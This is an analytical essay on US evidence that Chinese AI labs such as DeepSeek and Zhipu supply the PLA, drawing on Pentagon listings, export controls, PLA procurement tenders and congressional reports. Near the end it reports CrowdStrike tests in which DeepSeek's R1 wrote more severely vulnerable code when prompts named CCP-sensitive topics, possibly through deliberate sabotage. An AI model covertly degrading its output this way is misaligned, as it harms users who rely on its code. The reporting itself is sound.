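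The witnesses can also be advocates. Silverado, a Washington policy group, testified in 2025 about China's production of older-generation chips and recommended tariffs on components. It later thanked the Commission for citing its testimony in the annual report. Most legislatures gather evidence this way, and there is nothing improper in it, but an argument repeated from testimony in the annual report does not gain independent support.

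In the 2025 transmittal letter, the Commission's leaders point to its mandate from Congress and the agreement of both parties' appointees. This is a reasonable defense against the charge of partisanship, but it is less convincing against the charge that the appointees share the same assumptions, because Democrats and Republicans in Washington largely agree about China.

The criticism applies more to a report's statements about what "China is seeking" than to the purchase records it cites. Those statements involve judgment, which the commissioners' outlook can influence. A purchase record is equally good evidence whoever found it, provided others can look it up.

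### What it takes to be a "Chinese military company"

Section 1260H requires the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. A company can qualify if the PLA owns it, controls it or uses it as an agent. The Pentagon can also list a company as a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defense industrial base, a much broader category.

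Congress defined several kinds of contributor. Some have an obvious military connection, such as companies that hold a military production license or advertise on a military procurement platform. But the definition also covers companies in a military-civil fusion zone and those affiliated with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees much of the country's technology sector. It also includes any other entity that the secretary of defense considers appropriate. A company must still contribute to China's defense industrial base, but the Pentagon doesn't have to show that the company sold anything to the PLA.

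Companies can challenge a listing in federal court, where the judge decides whether the Pentagon had "substantial evidence" for it. The standard is deferential, but in March 2021 Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the designation of the phone maker Xiaomi, which the Pentagon had made under an older law with a narrower definition. The Pentagon had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder, Lei Jun. Contreras found this evidence far too weak because 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics and hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the award. The Pentagon dropped the designation that May.

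The companies have had less success challenging their listings under Section 1260H. In July 2025 Judge Paul Friedman upheld the listing of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. He interpreted the "defense industrial base" to include companies whose civilian products have substantial military uses.

Friedman's September 2025 ruling on the drone maker DJI is more relevant to AI labs. He rejected several of the Pentagon's arguments, including the claim that the Communist Party owned or controlled DJI. He upheld the listing anyway, because DJI had a state-granted status that brought government assistance and because its drones had substantial military uses. DJI's policy against military use did not change the result.

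Under the reasoning in the DJI ruling, the Pentagon might be able to list a lab whose open-weight models soldiers use, if it also found the right kind of state assistance. That listing would be legally correct even if the lab had never sold the PLA anything. A Section 1260H listing is therefore weaker evidence that a company supplies the PLA than the label "Chinese military company" suggests.

### Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the missing DeepSeek

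The Pentagon added Tencent, the owner of WeChat and a developer of AI models, to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. Tencent called the listing "clearly a mistake" and denied being a military company or supplier. The public notice did not explain the decision, in keeping with the Pentagon's practice of publishing names without reasons. The reasons usually become public only if a company sues.

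On October 7, 2025, Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg reportedly told Congress's armed services committees that Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD belonged on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Alibaba denied being a military company or part of any military-civil fusion strategy. The Pentagon publicly named Alibaba, Baidu and others in 2026, and Baidu also rejected the label.

In a letter of December 18, 2025, members of the House Select Committee on China (2025) and colleagues welcomed these moves and asked for more firms to be listed. They described the additional firms as "military-civil fusion contributors central to PLA modernization," using the statute's broader category. Reuters reported that DeepSeek was one of them. The request shows that the Pentagon had not listed DeepSeek by then, eight months after the committee called it a profound threat. This doesn't clear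 DeepSeek, since the Pentagon may not yet have considered such a young company, but it means nobody can cite a Pentagon designation from that period as evidence against it.

The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, published the same month, is less specific about companies than the list. It describes how China's commercial and academic AI developers had narrowed the gap with leading American models, which is a judgment about what the PLA could draw on.

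### Zhipu and the Entity List

Zhipu, a Beijing lab that grew out of Tsinghua University, is the clearest case of the US government accusing an AI developer of military work. The Commerce Department put Zhipu and several subsidiaries on the Entity List in January 2025, saying the companies advance China's military modernization by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

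Commerce can list an organization when it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the organization has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Officials must therefore have had specific facts about Zhipu, which makes the listing better evidence than a general statement about military-civil fusion. But they did not publish those facts, and "advancing military modernization" could describe a contract with the PLA or research that the PLA merely found useful. The listing is a reason to examine Zhipu more closely, as the two House chairmen did in November 2026, when they devoted an annex of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) report on Chinese models to Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force.

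A listing also does little to stop the PLA from using models a lab has already published. As Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the developer no longer controls those models.

### Bans on DeepSeek in government

US agencies began banning DeepSeek within days of its rise to fame. In January 2025 the Navy told its personnel not to use it, citing security and ethical concerns about the model's origin and use. NASA blocked it because its servers were outside the United States, and the Commerce Department later prohibited it on government devices to protect the department's information systems. In October 2026 the government ordered its removal from federal civilian systems.

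Data exposure alone is reason enough to ban an app from government computers, so such bans are not findings about the PLA, though people sometimes cite them as if they were.

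## Procurement records and contacts: signs of military use

A military tender that names DeepSeek is more direct evidence of military use than an app ban, because it records something the PLA itself did. The PLA posts many of its unclassified purchases on a public website, and since at least October 2024 it has requested Chinese language models by name in some of the notices. Some types of notice reveal more about the developers than others.

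### What a procurement notice contains

PLA units publish requests for proposals, which describe a task and its technical requirements and invite companies to bid. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. None was for a major weapons system. The requests were surprisingly explicit about sensitive capabilities, probably because the PLA wanted to attract commercial companies that had never worked with it.

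After a purchase, the PLA may publish an award notice, which names the winner and the closest competing bidders and usually gives the price.

A request that specifies DeepSeek shows that some unit wanted its model, but not that the purchase went ahead or that anyone at DeepSeek heard about it. An award to a reseller or integrator, a firm that installs other companies' technology, shows that the PLA paid someone to set the model up. The developer may have had no part in it, since the integrator can download an open-weight model for free. A record that names the lab itself as the paid supplier would be evidence that the lab supplied the PLA.

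Most of the public evidence on DeepSeek is of the weaker types. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. These are a tiny share of the notices on the procurement platform, which posts about 25,000 a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, an IT company in a coal-mining region, whose defense contracts were for AI hardware built mainly on Huawei chips. (In February 2026 the PLA banned 100 Trust from military procurement for a year for falsifying bid documents.) The PLA paid 100 Trust, which could have obtained DeepSeek's model without paying or telling DeepSeek.

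Outsiders have trouble checking this evidence. According to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, a Reuters story about the same research, the Jamestown analysis covered several hundred tenders, and Reuters could not verify all of them. The requests CSET collected are no longer online, and CSET does not publish references to individual documents.

### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

The largest public study of award notices, also from CSET, is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). It covers 2,857 AI-related notices from January 2023 to December 2024. It counts 3,789 organizations that bid and 1,560 that won at least one contract, and looks closely at the 338 that won two or more.

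Eleven of the fifteen biggest contract winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defense ties. China Electronics Technology Group won 90 contracts, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92. But 243 of the 338 repeat winners were companies that did not report any state ownership. They won 764 contracts in total, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions. Their contracts were smaller, averaging about $170,000, compared with $747,000 for state-owned enterprises.

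This is consistent with the 2019 estimate that only 2 percent of China's private high-tech firms did defense work, because a small fraction of a very large number of firms can still win many contracts.

iFlytek Digital won 20 awards, the most of any private firm, including one for a speech-processing and translation system. Its former parent, iFlytek, is a well-known AI developer. iFlytek reportedly sold its stake in 2021, but the new owners included iFlytek executives. The award notice for the speech system is evidence of supply because it names a company close to an AI developer and describes what it sold. It also shows that such companies sometimes sell openly to the PLA.

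The study provides very little evidence about DeepSeek because its data end a month before R1 came out. It also excludes classified contracts, and a lab that won only one contract would not have been among the 338 firms studied closely. CSET also defines "AI-related" broadly. Many of the private suppliers that McFaul and colleagues describe make drones, simulators or satellite-imaging software, and their sales to the PLA are weak evidence about whether language-model labs do business with it.

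### The tenders in the November 2026 report

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published a joint report on Chinese AI models. It is 50 pages long and makes 12 policy recommendations (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Most of it is about American businesses that use the models, and none of the headings of its five findings mentions the PLA. The investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed-door roundtables with federal agencies, industry and academics.

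Airbnb's files can show what Airbnb does with Qwen but are no help on what the PLA does with it. For that the committees turned to Chinese procurement records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five of them:

- In October 2024, a notice called for Zhipu's GLM models to run on a military office network, where users could adapt them.
- A January 2026 notice was for servers to run an "intelligent command information system," on which developers could use DeepSeek as well as Qwen.
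- In May, a request for comments named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models, which had to run on an internal network with no internet access. The military wanted them for writing software and building AI agents.
- A July 2 notice asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records, check their quality and assist with clinical decisions.
- A July 10 notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a network on which personnel practice attacking and defending computers. The model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration."

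These records are good evidence that the PLA wants to use Chinese commercial models, for office work as well as for fighting. They are weaker evidence of a special relationship with any lab, because the buyers appear to treat the models as interchangeable products that anyone can get. Three of the five records name models from competing companies, and the medical notice would accept either of two. A unit that relied on DeepSeek's engineers would have less reason to accept Qwen instead.

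The cyber-range notice is the most worrying of the five, and it names only DeepSeek. Here is how it bears on the five claims about a lab and the PLA:

| Claim | What the cyber-range notice adds |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Nothing. Chinese law applied to DeepSeek before the notice and would apply without it. |
| Association | Nothing. A unit can specify a model without knowing anyone who made it. |
| Use | Strong evidence of intended use. An award notice or a record of installation would make it stronger. |
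| Supply | Very little. Any contractor could install the model. A contract or support agreement with DeepSeek would show supply. |
| Direction | Nothing. The unit asked for a model that already existed. An order for DeepSeek to train a new one would be evidence. |

Plans to use DeepSeek for hacking practice are still a serious matter for the United States, but the committees did not identify a live operation in which the Chinese military had used it.

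### The visits to Zhipu

The strongest evidence of contact between a lab and the PLA concerns Zhipu, which was already on the Entity List. The committees wrote in Annex A of the joint report that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters. The committees understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare.

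IANS reported that the visits took place "on several occasions," most recently in August 2026, but did not say exactly how many there were or how anyone detected them. The method matters because phone location data, for example, could place a device at an address without revealing whom its owner met, while an intercepted message might reveal the purpose of a meeting. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed. Annex A is less than a page long, though the report also has a classified annex that could contain more.

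The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence reports, that phrase normally means the information is credible and plausible but not well enough corroborated for high confidence. The channel could be used for sales, technical advice or requests for help. It could also be one-sided, since an intelligence unit might visit a leading AI company to see a demonstration, recruit staff or warn it about foreign spies.

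Even so, repeated visits are much better evidence than the April 2025 report's point about Liang's old teacher. They are recent, involve the company itself, and would be considerably more likely if Zhipu worked with the bureau than if it didn't. The bureau also had an obvious reason to be interested. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If the committees identified the visitors correctly, the visits are solid evidence of association and suggestive evidence that Zhipu supplied the bureau. They are not evidence about DeepSeek or Moonshot.

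### Could the PLA simply download the models?

The main objection to the procurement evidence is that the PLA doesn't need a lab's cooperation to use an open-weight model. According to the joint report, Airbnb told investigators that it ran customized Qwen models on servers in the United States for customer support. Airbnb and DoorDash both said that they had never paid a Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. If Airbnb can adapt Qwen without Alibaba's help, a PLA institute presumably can too. The May request, which required that the models run without internet access, describes this kind of arrangement.

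The PLA has also worked with an American model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a chatbot for military intelligence and decision-making. Meta's license prohibited military use, and Meta said the researchers had no authorization. Few people would conclude that Meta supplies the PLA. DeepSeek's license for its V3 model, released in December 2024, also banned military use, but R1 came out a month later under a standard open-source license without a ban.

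A mistake about model size is a small sign that some PLA researchers were working without DeepSeek's advice. According to Cheung and Lau's summary, experts at the PLA's artillery and air defense academy thought R1 was too large for small autonomous platforms and preferred the "more compact" V3. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, so the two models are the same size, and DeepSeek's staff could have told the researchers this.

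The Llama case shows that the PLA can use a model without its developer's help, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek has given none. The PLA had no realistic way to get help from Meta's engineers, but DeepSeek's are in Hangzhou, and their help would save time for a unit adapting a large model to its own data and Huawei chips. The objection is also weaker for Zhipu, which makes much of its money by installing models on customers' own servers. A tender for GLM might well lead to a paid contract with Zhipu, so investigators should try to match the October 2024 notice with an award.

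### The hawks' reply: support, money and law

The hawks' most direct answer to the download objection comes from the State Department. In June 2025 a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The support went "above and beyond open-source access" to the models, according to Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China’s military, evading export controls*. The official also told Reuters that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions.

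If the US official's claim of willing support is true, DeepSeek is supplying the Chinese military. The claim deserves to be taken seriously because the official presumably had access to intelligence, but the official was anonymous and did not name an institution, a date or a service. TVB News' *US official* (2025) gives only one figure, that PLA procurement records referred to DeepSeek more than 150 times. Those references could all be requests for a model that the buyers meant to download, so the figure supports the claim that the military uses DeepSeek's models but not the claim that DeepSeek willingly helps it. Seventeen months later, after classified briefings, the two House committees were still citing tenders in public.

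Nvidia's support for DeepSeek is better documented. In a January 28 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, based on Nvidia's records, Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently and had proposed packaging the models as a ready-made product for businesses (House Select Committee on China, 2026). As evidence of the help, he quoted internal Nvidia reporting that V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours" of training and that the gains came from an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware." Both phrases also appear in DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report. Nvidia's staff may have been repeating DeepSeek's account of its own work, in which case the quotations don't show how much Nvidia contributed.

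The letter contains even less evidence about the PLA. Moolenaar conceded that when Nvidia helped DeepSeek, the company "appeared to be exactly what it claimed: a civilian AI research ..." He cited the Jamestown research as confirming that the PLA was integrating DeepSeek into military capabilities, and asked the Commerce Department to prevent "the type of access the PLA gained from DeepSeek." That wording suggests that DeepSeek gave the PLA something, but Cheung and Lau had described tenders, research papers and pilot projects, and called adoption "nascent."

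Moolenaar's better argument is for strict limits on exports of Nvidia's H200 chips, because a seller who must certify that its chips won't serve the military can't know what a Chinese customer will do with them. Probasco and colleagues similarly concluded that looser export controls would help the PLA, in part because it uses Chinese language models trained on American chips. This argument holds even if DeepSeek has had no contact with the military, since the PLA benefits from any good model that a Chinese lab publishes. But the PLA also benefits from American open-weight models such as Llama, which Meta trained on Nvidia chips and PLA researchers then adapted. Export controls can slow the Chinese labs, but they can't keep the PLA from downloading these American models.

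State money is also part of the reply. The joint report's Annex B covers state support for Chinese AI developers, and the House Homeland Security Committee wrote that the leading ones sustain heavy losses with help from "state investment funds, state-owned shareholders, and subsidized compute." Zhipu, for example, took investments from state-backed funds or companies in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu in March 2025. DeepSeek's early money, by contrast, apparently came from Liang's hedge fund. A state shareholder can press a lab for favors and may learn about its plans. But a city fund usually invests to attract a promising company and its jobs, and it does not belong to the PLA. Share purchases by a defense conglomerate or a military research fund would be much stronger evidence of military ties.

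The last part of the reply is about legal compulsion. Moolenaar wrote that military-civil fusion "erases the line" between civilian and military development and that Chinese law compels every entity to cooperate with state intelligence. Like the intelligence law, this shows only that labs are exposed to state demands. But it makes the objection about downloads less reassuring for the future, since a lab that has given the PLA nothing so far might find it hard to refuse.

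### Risk without any order from Beijing

Some critics of Chinese AI argue separately that wide adoption of Chinese models is dangerous even if the PLA is not involved and Beijing does nothing. In their view, foreign businesses come to depend on the models, which gives the Communist Party leverage. The models also carry the party's ideology and their own security flaws into foreign systems, and Chinese intelligence gets more places to attack.

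Some evidence supports the claim about security. In the January letter, Moolenaar cited tests by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, which ran R1 on its own computers. R1 became up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, such as the Uyghurs or Falun Gong. CrowdStrike could not determine why. The cause may be deliberate sabotage or a side effect of training the model to avoid those subjects.

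A company choosing a model should care about this, but it is an argument about product safety and economic dependence, and it would hold even if DeepSeek had no connection to the PLA. Combining it with the tenders makes the military case look stronger than it is.

### What the companies say

DeepSeek has said little about military use. Neither the company nor China's defense ministry answered Reuters' questions about it in October 2025, according to NDTV. Alibaba and Zhipu have rejected the US government's accusations, as described earlier, but their denials don't conflict with the tenders, because Alibaba can truthfully say that it is not a military company while a PLA hospital runs Qwen.

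American investigators have had little chance to ask follow-up questions. Razdan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that Chinese technology firms declined to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress in July 2026. Observers took the refusal as a sign of a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy. If they are right, the refusal is poor evidence that any one company has something to hide. A Chinese lab with no military customers would also have reason to stay quiet, since publicly distancing itself from the PLA could get it into trouble at home.
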